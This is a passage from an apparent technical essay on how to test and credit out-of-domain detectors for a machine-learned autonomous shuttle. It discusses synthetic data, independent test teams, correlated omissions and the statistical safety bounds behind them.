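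Altering real images is a cheaper alternative. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, used it to train a monitor for a network that reads German speed-limit signs. They began with 4,110 small photographs of signs, on which the network was 98% accurate. To imitate fog or spray, they mixed each pixel's colour *x* with a haze colour *H*:

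*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εH*

When *ε* is 0 the image is unchanged, and when it is 1 only haze remains. The researchers also blurred the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, to imitate rain or grease on the lens. After looking at some results, they reduced the maximum strengths to avoid unrealistic images. Combining each of five haze levels with each of five blur levels gave 25 sets, with 102,750 images in total.

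They labelled each set by the sign reader's accuracy on it. Accuracy was at least 70% in 15 sets, which they treated as normal operation. It was between 40% and 70% in seven, where the car should limit its speed, and below 40% in three, where the car should stop driving itself. A second network then learned to predict these labels from the images and was right 92% of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 of the 25 sets were labelled "normal" and a monitor that always gave that answer would have been right 60% of the time. The team also shuffled the altered images before setting a fifth of them aside for testing, so nearly every test image had other versions of the same photograph in the training data. The result shows that a network can recognise two familiar alterations, but it is weak evidence about real rain or fog. Vardal and colleagues describe the experiments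 as initial and want to study how well such alterations reflect real conditions.

The images' labels are also based on the sign reader's performance, not on an operational design domain (ODD). A slightly hazy image can violate an ODD's visibility limit even if the sign reader still works, so testers of an out-of-domain detector would have to relabel the images.

For fog, physics offers a way to do it. If visibility *V* is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, then uniform fog gives an object at distance *d* a haze strength of about

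*ε* = 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*)

At the shuttle's visibility limit of 100 metres, a sign 20 metres away has a haze strength *ε* of 0.45 and a house 80 metres away has 0.91. Using one *ε* for the whole image is therefore reasonable for a close-cropped sign but wrong for a street. Testers who know the distance to each object can choose a visibility first, calculate the haze from it and label the image accordingly. They still have to watch for clues that real fog would remove, such as sharp shadows from a sunny day.

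Altering data works surprisingly well for the shuttle's worst case. The testers can take real footage of mapped roadworks and delete the roadworks from the detector's copy of the map, which puts the state outside the domain while keeping the images real. The resulting sample is much better than one with no roadworks, but it is still biased, because a planned closure with barriers and signs is more likely to be on the map than an emergency repair with two cones.

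### What the description of the domain leaves out

Most of these methods start from a written description of the domain. In its 2022 guidance for autonomous systems (SCSC-153B), the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, recommends negation as an easy way to create powerful tests. For a pedestrian detector, that means including images that definitely should not count as containing pedestrians. Testers can do the same with an ODD by negating each condition in turn, so that "clear air" becomes fog and "daylight" becomes darkness.

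Testers can derive outside states by negating the domain's conditions, but only the conditions that are written down. A mapped street under half a metre of water on a bright, clear afternoon satisfies all four conditions in the shuttle's approval. Under a literal reading, the flooded street is inside the domain, and a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. The approval would need a limit on standing water before the tests could include floods as outside states.

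Other limits are in the domain description but can't be detected from an image. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a domain restricted to Munich. A typical learned detector is unlikely to distinguish images of Munich from images of other German cities. Outside data are abundant, since any photograph of Hamburg will do, but they have to be labelled using the camera's position because nobody can reliably identify the city from the picture. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers should specify the domain by features such as weather and pedestrian characteristics. If a city limit is a legal condition, developers can't drop it and have to enforce it with a position check.

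Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on such descriptions at all. People write the description in terms of roads, weather and traffic, then use it to shape both the training data and the tests. But a neural network works with arrays of numbers, and the conditions under which it performs well may not match those categories. They give the example of an object detector that labelled a painting on the side of a building as a bus. They argue that adding more detail to the description and more edge cases to the tests would only "plug a few more holes" and could create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find its actual domain, use the gaps to plan safety measures and build better detectors from the result. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is.

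The proposal would help developers find conditions that nobody thought to write down. But it can't replace the written domain as the standard for an out-of-domain detector, because a mural that confuses the shuttle's camera is still on a permitted street in permitted weather. If the model defines which samples are outside, the set might also need revising after each retraining.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the description itself from recorded conditions, such as altitude and speed. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded inside condition. The height of bump *i* at a new condition *x*, written *α*ᵢ(*x*), is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into one score:

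*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*))

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. A condition counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using separate inside data and a limit on the share that may be wrongly excluded. The method then checks conditions that people have labelled as outside. If any of them scores too high, an algorithm repeatedly narrows the bump that contributes most until they all score safely below the threshold.

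This method can capture relationships between conditions that an expert would struggle to write down, but somebody must still supply the outside samples and their labels. The finished domain excludes all of those samples by construction, so a detector built from it would show a miss rate of zero when tested on them, whatever its true miss rate. The method also can't use a condition that nobody measured. And it treats conditions far from all the data as outside, even if the only reason is that nobody has driven in them yet. For example, if no recordings were made above 30 °C, a heatwave could put a system outside its domain even if the system could handle the heat.

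### What current guidance requires

Guidance for developers is far more specific about data from inside the operational design domain than about data from outside it. Version 1.1 of the SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, dated July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its concept paper on machine learning in 2024.

| Guidance | Inside data | Outside data |
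|---|---|---|
| SACE 1.1 | Enough tests of each feature of the domain, of combinations of features, of operating scenarios and of rare, dangerous cases | Hazardous scenarios from the features people can anticipate, and evidence that the system recognises the boundary |
| SCSC-153B | Documented collection, data suited to the required behaviour and an appropriate level of test coverage | Evidence that the system detects inputs inconsistent with its training data with suitable accuracy |
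| EASA's concept paper | Complete and representative training, validation and test data | A system able to monitor whether its inputs are within the domain, and requirements for detecting OOD inputs |

None of these outside requirements specifies that fog, snow and darkness should appear in a test in the proportions a system will encounter. The Safety Critical Systems Club doesn't even set an acceptable error rate. Depending on the application, "suitably accurate" may mean no misses, no false alarms or not too many of either. It also suggests training a detector on synthetic examples of inconsistent inputs. Developers who then tested the detector on more examples from the same generator would repeat the mistake that Shafaei and colleagues exposed with their third image collection.

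A stricter requirement could resemble EASA's rules for inside data. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that EASA considers data representative if developers sample them according to the distribution prescribed for the input space. They write that developers should base that distribution on representative real-world data if they have them. Otherwise, developers should use, in order of preference, data from a trusted simulation, a physical assumption, or expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, developers mark the distribution as undefined.

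The shuttle's testers could do the same for outside states, using the mix that the operator works out from weather, sunset and roadworks records.

To compare the data with the chosen distribution, Stefani and colleagues recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence, alongside another measure. They rejected the chi-squared test, a common alternative, as unsuitable for large datasets. For the shuttle's operational mix *w* and test mix *v*, the divergence is

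*K* = Σ *w*ₖ ln(*w*ₖ/*v*ₖ)

The measure is zero when the two mixes are identical. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though EASA sets no such limits. The formula breaks down when a kind is missing from the test, so they replace a zero share with one in a million. With that replacement, the shuttle's original test mix, which had 60% fog and no roadworks, scores 1.72, well above the 0.5 threshold for failure.

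A good score is less informative, because the divergence doesn't reflect how well the detector performs on each kind of state. For example, suppose the test mix is 42% fog, 28% snow, 22% darkness and 8% roadworks, and the true mix is 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The divergence is 0.03, which counts as excellent. But the test gives a miss rate of 6.3% when the true rate is 10.3%, because roadworks, which the detector usually misses, are the only kind underrepresented in the test.

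## Why independent teams should specify the test data

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares of only those kinds of state that somebody has listed, so it can't detect a kind that is missing from both the test data and the operator's records.

Suppose the shuttle's developers read "clear air" in the approval and think of fog but not of smoke from a burning field. Their training data will contain no smoke, so the detector may well accept a smoky street as normal. If they also write the test plan, they will probably leave out smoke for the same reason, and the measured miss rate won't reflect the weakness. If they had forgotten smoke only during training, the test would have exposed the problem.

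A second team can break this link, but only to the extent that it forgets different things.

### Running the tests, reviewing them and writing the list

An outside laboratory could run the developers' test set and count the misses itself. This would guard against counting mistakes and against a threshold that the developers adjusted after seeing the results. But if the test set contains no smoke, the laboratory can't measure how often the detector misses smoke.

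An outside reviewer could read the test plan and ask what is missing. If the plan lists fog, snow, darkness and roadworks, the reviewer might think of smoke, but it is easier to ask whether the fog is thick enough than to think of a condition that isn't listed.

With independent specification, a separate team lists states outside the operational design domain before seeing the developers' list, and the testers collect samples of every state the team listed. The test data would still include smoke even if the developers' staff ran the tests afterwards, under supervision.

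Guidance doesn't always separate these activities. Hodge and colleagues write that independent testers must verify a model before deployment. They also want separate training and test datasets, with only the training set available while the model learns. The shuttle's developers could satisfy both conditions by compiling two datasets without smoke and giving one to an outside laboratory for testing. But Hodge and colleagues also ask for test samples that probe the limits of the model's performance, which gives the laboratory a reason to look for data beyond what it receives.

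Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of template safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, including one for "guards" that detect when a system has left its permitted conditions. They expect tests of the subtler guards to need more diverse data than tests of the model being guarded, and possibly more data as well. They suggest independent review and analysis if someone doubts that the developers have properly validated a guard's confidence measure, or that a model of the environment is detailed enough to test the guards. A good reviewer might notice that a condition such as smoke is missing from the test data, but the template doesn't require anyone to draw up a second list of conditions.

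### Why separate teams omit the same kinds

If each of two teams omits 20% of the kinds of outside state, the share that both omit is 4% (20% × 20%) only if their omissions are statistically independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such independence is unlikely, using computer programs instead of lists of states.

They imagined a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the proportion whose program would fail on it. If a project picks two programmers at random, and they never communicate, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging *θ*(*x*)² over the inputs that occur in use gives the overall chance that both programs fail.

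The argument carries over to omissions. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a randomly chosen team omits kind *k*. Then

chance that two teams both omit a kind = mean of *p*ₖ² = (mean of *p*ₖ)² + variance of *p*ₖ

The variance is zero only if every kind is equally easy to forget. Otherwise, the two teams share more omissions than we would expect from multiplying their omission rates, even if they have never met. Eckhardt and Lee stress that independence in their model describes how the project selects the programmers, and doesn't imply that the programs fail independently.

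Here is an invented example with 100 kinds of outside state, of which 80 are familiar and 20 are obscure:

| Kinds | Chance that a team omits each one | Average number omitted by one team | Average number omitted by both of two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 familiar | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 20 obscure | 80% | 16 | 12.8 |
| All 100 | 20% | 20 | 13 |

If the developers have forgotten a kind, there is a 65% chance that the second team has forgotten it too. Of the 20 kinds the developers omit, the second team therefore also omits 13 on average, rather than 4, and finds only 7.

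The number of kinds that every team omits falls slowly as more teams are added. It averages about 10 with three teams and between six and seven with five, and it takes 14 teams to bring the average below one.

These shared omissions distort the measured miss rate. Suppose all 100 kinds are equally common in use, and the detector misses 60% of states of the kinds its developers forgot but only 2% of the rest. Its true miss rate is 13.6%. Using the average numbers of kinds, the developers' test gives 2% and a test based on the second team's list gives 7.1%. If the second team's omissions had been unrelated to the developers', its test would have given 13.6%, because the kinds the developers forgot would have made up the same share of its list as of the full 100.

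Eckhardt and Lee weight inputs by how often they occur, so the lists in the example leave out a smaller share if obscure kinds are also rare. If the 20 obscure kinds account for only 5% of the time outside the operational design domain, one team's list leaves out 8.8% of that time on average. Two teams' combined list leaves out 3.4%, compared with the 0.8% we would expect from multiplying the two teams' averages.

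The way the teams combine their lists also affects how many kinds of test data they omit. Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that take a majority vote among programs, and found that adding programs doesn't help on inputs that most programmers get wrong, since the majority is then usually wrong too. Keeping only the kinds of test data that at least two of three teams listed could cause the same problem. In the example, this would omit 18.5 kinds on average, barely fewer than a single team would. Keeping every kind that any team listed reduces the omissions to about 10.

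The probabilities in this example are guesses. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about *θ* for real software either, so they worked out the consequences of several possible distributions.

### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter picks the majority's answer. Its reliability calculations were based on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson published their test of this assumption in 1986.

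In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from one specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every program on a million further tests and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

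Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 127 such tests if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated that the difference was about 100 standard deviations. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One of the shared faults resembled an omission from a test plan. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students did this by checking the angle they form. Points on a line can form an angle of 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every test that the second failed. Knight and Leveson blame incomplete analysis of the cases, not the specification.

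Separating the students geographically didn't prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave similar answers, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

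The experiment did not study test data. It covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that they don't know whether the result extends to other programs, and that it doesn't show N-version programming to be useless. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. For test data, the result is good evidence that people who work apart can still overlook the same case, but the shuttle's operator can't use it to estimate how many kinds of outside state two teams would both overlook.

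### Making the teams differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams come from the same population and find the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let the teams use different methods. They show that this reduces the chance of joint failure and that in theory the programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

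For omissions, let *p*ₖ be the chance that the first team omits kind *k*, and *q*ₖ the chance that the second does. The chance that both omit it is *p*ₖ*q*ₖ, and averaging over the kinds gives

mean of *p*ₖ*q*ₖ = (mean of *p*ₖ) × (mean of *q*ₖ) + covariance of *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ

If the second team is good at finding what the first tends to forget, the covariance is negative and the result is better than independence. In the example, suppose each team still has 20 kinds that it omits 80% of the time and 80 that it omits 5% of the time. The number that both omit depends on how far their weak spots coincide:

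| Weak spots of the two teams | Average number of kinds omitted by both |
|---|---|
| The same 20 kinds | 13.0 |
| 10 in common, 10 different for each team | 7.4 |
| 20 different kinds for each team | 1.8 |

Each team omits 20 kinds on average in all three rows. Adding a second team that uses different methods can therefore help more than adding several similar teams.

A team that is worse overall can even be worth choosing. Suppose the second team omits 45% of the kinds that the developers find familiar, but only 20% of those they find obscure. It omits 40 kinds on average, twice as many as the developers, but the two teams share only five omissions. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) reach a similar conclusion about methods for finding faults in a program in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. How well a combination works depends on both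 how good each method is and how the methods' blind spots are related.

The idea also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends a model of redundant hardware whose chance of failure varies with its operating environment. Similar components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they are more likely to fail in the same environments. This need not happen with components that are deliberately different.

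These results are theoretical, and a project can't assume that two teams with different methods have different blind spots. But Littlewood and Miller show that, in their model, teams that make different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. For the shuttle, the developers could sensibly start from the approval, and the second team from records of what has gone wrong on the town's roads.

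### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between the two teams' lists offers some evidence about how many kinds neither team listed, through a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

For lists, this Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

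estimated number of kinds = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *s*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *s* is the number of kinds on both. In the example with two similar teams, each lists 80 of the 100 kinds on average and 73 kinds are on both lists. The estimate is 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88. The combined list has 87 kinds on it, so the operator would conclude that the teams had missed at most one. They have missed 13.

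The estimate is too low because the method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Here, about 72 of the 73 shared kinds are familiar ones, which nearly every team lists. The large overlap shows that both teams are good at listing familiar kinds, but the calculation treats it as evidence that they have listed nearly everything. This error occurs because some kinds are more obscure than others, which is also why two teams omitted 13 kinds instead of 4.

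If the two teams have no weak spots in common, about 62 kinds are on both lists and the estimate is 104, close to the truth. If they share half of their weak spots, the estimate is 95. The operator can't tell from the two lists how many weak spots the teams share. An estimate well above the length of the combined list is a clear sign that kinds are missing, but an estimate close to that length is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

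A third team can help check the estimate. In the example with similar teams, it would add nearly three new kinds on average, although the estimate allowed for at most one. That would show the estimate was wrong, but not by how much.

Someone also has to decide which entries match, because one team may write "smoke" and the other "visibility reduced by fire". If missed matches reduce the number of shared kinds from 73 to 60, the estimate rises from 88 to 107. Copying lowers the estimate. If both teams took 30 kinds from the same published checklist, those kinds are certain to overlap and make the lists look more complete than they are. The operator should leave them out of the calculation.

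The operator also cannot settle the matter by testing whether the teams are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when programs must be extremely reliable. A more basic difficulty with lists is that nobody can count the kinds that everyone forgot.

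### What independence requires in practice

The second team can't be completely separate from the developers, because it needs to know the limits of the ODD. Knight and Leveson observe that separately written programs must also share some statement of requirements. The developers can give the second team the limits, such as a visibility of 100 metres, without sharing their own list of states outside the ODD.

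Even relying on the limits can lead both teams to overlook the same states. If each team only negates the four conditions in the shuttle's approval, neither will list a flooded street. The second team therefore needs sources other than the approval.

Other shared materials cause similar problems:

| What the teams share | What both may omit | Another source for the second team |
|---|---|---|
| The approval document | Floods, which it doesn't mention | The council's records of road closures |
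| Recordings from residents' cars | Places where drivers turned back | Call-outs by the fire service |
| A simulator that can draw fog but not smoke | Smoke | Real footage of smoke |

Different wording or formats don't make test plans independent if the same person writes them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, who gave programmers specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only". The same would be true of two test plans from one consultant, even if one were a spreadsheet and the other a simulator script.

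This could become more tempting as text gets easier to produce. Now that language models have made programs easier to write, people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The shuttle's operator could ask a language model for 20 lists of outside states in an afternoon. But lists from the same model may well leave out the same states, so it would be unwise to count them as the work of 20 teams.

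The team also needs a reason to find problems. A contractor whose next job depends on the developers' goodwill may be reluctant to list something that would delay the launch. It would be better for the operator or an insurer to pay for the work, and to pay the same whether the detector passes or fails.

Finally, the second team shouldn't see the detector or its results before finalizing its list. If the team knows that the detector handles snow badly, it may add a lot of snow. The miss rate would then depend on how hard the team had tried to defeat this detector. A team that wanted to be helpful could bias the miss rate downward.

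Information can also leak between teams indirectly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which one team finds a fault in a common specification and the managers send a correction to every team. Similarly, if the second test team asks whether smoke counts as "clear air" and the operator copies the answer to the developers, both lists will include smoke. This helps the detector, but the operator can no longer treat the match as a sign that the lists are complete. Knight and Leveson limited such leaks by answering questions by email and telling everyone only when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification.

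A serious argument against keeping teams apart is that it limits communication. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against errors in the requirements. A second test team that can't talk to the developers may misread one of the domain's limits and collect hundreds of samples that are actually inside the domain.

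The teams can solve much of this by writing their lists separately and handing over dated copies before they meet to compare lists and correct misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson describe a similar approach in a software project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who checked two independent formal specifications against each other before anyone wrote the programs. Comparing the lists can remove errors, but it cannot reveal a kind that both lists leave out.

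The second team's list is also much less useful once the developers have trained on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Suppose the developers in the 100-kind example retrain the detector on all 87 kinds in the combined list, and a new test on those kinds shows that it misses 2% of each. The detector still misses 60% of states of the other 13 kinds, so its true miss rate is 9.5%. A similar third team, working from scratch, would measure about 4%, which is still too low but would show that the 2% figure was wrong. An operator who expects several rounds of retraining should therefore keep some teams in reserve.

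### More kinds, but not their proportions

Suppose the second team does everything right and adds smoke to the shuttle's list. The detector misses 80% of smoke, which makes up 2% of the shuttle's time outside its operational design domain. If the other four kinds keep their relative shares of the remaining 98%, the true miss rate is 11.7%.

The testers now have five kinds of out-of-domain state and don't know how common each one is, so they collect the same number of samples of each. The new test has better coverage, but its estimated miss rate of 29% is far too high. The original test, in which 60% of the samples were fog and none were roadworks, gave 0.92%, which was far too low.

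Asking more teams doesn't solve this. If nine out of ten teams list smoke, that shows smoke is easy to think of, not that it is common. Every team might list an earthquake, even though the shuttle may never experience one.

The proportions still have to come from records of the operation. An independent team can tell the shuttle's operator that the weighted sum should include smoke, but the operator has to use those records to find out how often the fields burn.

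## What safety claim the measured error rate can support

With records of weather, roadworks and fires, the operator can weight the test results and calculate a miss rate. But a regulator who has to approve the shuttle will want to know how often it is likely to do something unsafe, and the miss rate is only one part of that calculation. (The examples below leave smoke out again and use the earlier miss rate of 10.3%.)

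### Adding exposure and failures inside the domain

Call an outcome unsafe if the model produces a dangerous output and nothing intercepts it. This can happen in two ways. While the shuttle is inside its operational design domain, for a share 1 − *q* of its operation, the model fails with probability *s*, and a monitor for model errors catches a share *d* of those failures. While the shuttle is outside, the out-of-domain detector fails to notice with probability *m*. Nobody knows how often the model fails after a miss, so the calculation assumes that it always does. The probability *p* of an unsafe outcome is then

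*p* ≤ *s*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *qm*

False alarms don't appear because the formula counts every stop as safe, which may be generous among roadworks.

For the shuttle, *qm* is 0.05% × 10.3%, or about 0.005% of its running time. Without a detector, *m* would be 1 and the term would be 0.05%, so the detector can lower the total by at most 0.05 percentage points. Whether the operator needs to know the miss rate depends on the target. If the regulator accepts a *p* of 0.2%, the operator can assume that the detector misses everything and still use only a quarter of the allowance. If the target is 0.01%, the 0.05% exposure is five times the target, so the operator must show a miss rate below 20%, even if the model never fails inside the domain.

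### The stop-sign example

Kläs and colleagues work through this kind of sum for their German stop-sign recogniser. Their target is that it should overlook a stop sign without giving a warning less than 0.2% of the time, at 99.99% confidence. Each new consideration changes the failure rate that they can allow inside the domain:

| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted failure rate inside the domain |
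|---|---|
| Test results only, as if the car never left its domain | 0.20% |
| An exposure of 0.05%, with no detection | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches 30% of failures inside the domain | 0.21% |
| A satellite position check that catches 49.5% of outside use | 0.25% |

In the first row, the recogniser passes if it overlooks fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. The 30% in the third row is a lower bound calculated from a monitor that catches 85 of about 200 failures.

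The published formula contains a small error. It subtracts *sd* for the failures that the monitor catches, but those failures occur only while the car is inside its domain, so the term should be *s*(1 − *q*)*d*. Omitting the factor (1 − *q*) makes the bound on *p* too low by *sqd*, which is 0.00003 percentage points here. This doesn't change any figure in the table, but it would matter for a system that spent much of its time outside its domain.

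The 99.99% confidence level suits the two figures that come from counting images, although their chances of error add up, so the two bounds together hold with at least 99.98% confidence. It is harder to justify for exposure. Kläs and colleagues accept that data alone usually can't determine exposure, and ask experts for estimates pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence. Experts would then have to be wrong in at most one of every 10,000 such estimates, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

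In this example, wrong labels tighten the limit even more than exposure does. If 0.1% of the test images have the wrong label, and each wrong label could hide a real failure, the permitted rate in the last row falls from 0.25% to 0.15%. In the first row, the recogniser is then allowed to miss at most 63 signs.

### Should a learned detector get any credit?

Kläs and colleagues include the position check's effect in their formula and would estimate it from available data and expert opinion. They leave out the effect of a learned detector for lack of a representative sample from outside the operational design domain.

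Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a similar distinction. In their example, engineers can confidently guard an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A guard that needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings offers much weaker assurance, because its perception may be wrong. They also insist that whatever decides whether a system is inside its domain must be shown to be accurate enough.

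But the credit for the position check already depends on an assumption about the outside. It catches 49.5% of outside use only if half of that use is abroad. If only a fifth were abroad, it would catch 19.8%. In the notation of the weighted sum, Kläs and colleagues have calculated

*m* = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505

They use a measured or conservative figure for one kind of state outside the operational design domain and assume the worst case for all the others. Mathematically, the shuttle's operator could do the same for fog.

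Say that the testers collect 1,000 independent samples each of fog, snow and darkness, find 2, 10 and 50 misses, and calculate upper bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence. They have no roadworks samples, and they allow 2% of outside time for kinds that nobody has listed:

| Kind of outside state | Share of outside time | Upper bound on miss rate | Adds to overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
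| Fog | 39.2% | 0.77% | 0.30% |
| Snow | 24.5% | 1.91% | 0.47% |
| Darkness | 19.6% | 6.68% | 1.31% |
| Unmapped roadworks | 14.7% | 100% | 14.70% |
| Unlisted kinds | 2.0% | 100% | 2.00% |
| All | 100% | | 18.8% |

The operator can therefore claim to catch at least 81% of the time spent outside the domain. The bound is well above the true miss rate of 10.3%, mainly because of the roadworks. More footage of fog would hardly lower it, but a simple check might. If the council sent the shuttle its roadworks permits every morning, and the operator could show that comparing them with the map catches 80% of unmapped roadworks, the overall bound would fall to 7%.

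The weak point, as with thick and thin fog, is the assumption that the samples of each kind resemble what the shuttle will meet. Position checks also fail, but engineers know most of the causes, such as a blocked signal or an inaccurate map of the border. Nobody can list what might make a neural network fail in the same way. The objection of Kläs and colleagues is therefore strong for fog footage from another town or a simulator, but much weaker for samples that the operator recorded on its own route and sorted with its own weather records.

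The regulator could reasonably allow credit only for kinds with samples of that sort, and have the operator write each assumption next to the number that depends on it. If the operator can meet the target with *m* = 1, it is better off claiming no credit and treating whatever the detector catches as extra safety. Changing the vehicle's task can also help. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception.

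### What doubt does to the number

A bound on the miss rate can be wrong because the testers were unlucky or because one of their assumptions is false. Let *b* be the bound and *x* the probability that it is wrong for either reason. If the bound is right, the probability of a miss is at most *b*. If it is wrong, the probability could be as high as 1. Together,

P(miss) ≤ (1 − *x*)*b* + *x*

The clean test of about 3,000 independent samples gave a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence. If we read that confidence as 5% doubt, and add another 5% for the possibility that the samples don't represent the operation, *x* is at most 10%. The probability of a miss is then at most 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 10%. Almost all of this bound comes from the doubt, and it is about a hundred times the 0.1% in the test report.

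| Doubt from the statistics | Doubt about the assumption | Bound on the probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Reducing the statistical doubt is fairly easy. Moving from the first row to the second takes 7,598 samples without a miss instead of 2,995. To reach the third, the testers must be almost certain that the samples are representative, and more samples from the same source can't give them that certainty.

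Assuming a miss rate of 1 whenever the bound is wrong is very pessimistic, because a detector that missed everything could not have passed the test unless the test data were irrelevant. If the testers can defend a limit *c* on the miss rate that holds even when the bound is wrong, they can replace the last term with *xc*. If *c* is the earlier limit of 60%, which was the rate for roadworks, the 10.1% falls to 6.1%, provided that the list of kinds is complete.

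### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of being right

The 95% is how often the testing procedure gives a valid bound, not the probability that a particular detector that has passed the test meets the limit.

Suppose developers submit 100 detectors to the 2,995-sample test. One never misses, and the other 99 have miss rates just above 0.1%. The detector that never misses passes, along with about five of the others on average. Developers would claim with 95% confidence that each passing detector has a miss rate of at most 0.1%, but this would be true of only about one in six.

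To turn a test result into a degree of belief, assessors have to say what they believed beforehand. If they considered every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 3,000 clean samples they should be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, which happens to match the confidence level. They should also put the probability of a miss on the next sample at about 0.03%, far less than the 5.1% that the doubt formula gives with no doubt about the assumption. The formula gives a higher figure because it applies a miss rate of 100% to the remaining 5% of probability, while the uniform belief spreads that 5% over miss rates that are mostly only a little above 0.1%. Assessors therefore need to justify which figure they use.

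Bloomfield and Rushby show how much a justified prior belief can strengthen a prediction of failure-free operation. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. But if assessors have examined a system's design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the chance of another 10*n* hours without a failure is at least about 96%, whatever the failure rate would be if the system did contain faults.

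This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles and finds that it lets assessors use limited prior knowledge without becoming dangerously optimistic. The paper also warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic results.

For the shuttle, an engineer could form such a prior belief by examining the light sensor and its fixed limit. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand most machine-learning components well enough to do this, so the learned detector doesn't get the tenfold benefit. This is another reason, besides the lack of outside samples, to treat the detector differently from the light sensor.

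A system can also estimate its confidence while it runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from a mathematical proof that a system is safe under certain assumptions. They give each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, then combine the estimates into one figure for the guarantee. Because false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not, they measure a monitor's error in the unsafe direction only:

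largest value of [*c* − P(the assumption holds | the monitor reports *c*)]

If a monitor reports 99% on occasions when the assumption holds only 90% of the time, this error is at least nine percentage points. In experiments with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones did. For the shuttle, though, checking the reported 99% would require test data in which the assumption fails about as often as it does in reality, so we would again face the problem of sampling states outside the operational design domain.

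### Writing doubts into a safety case

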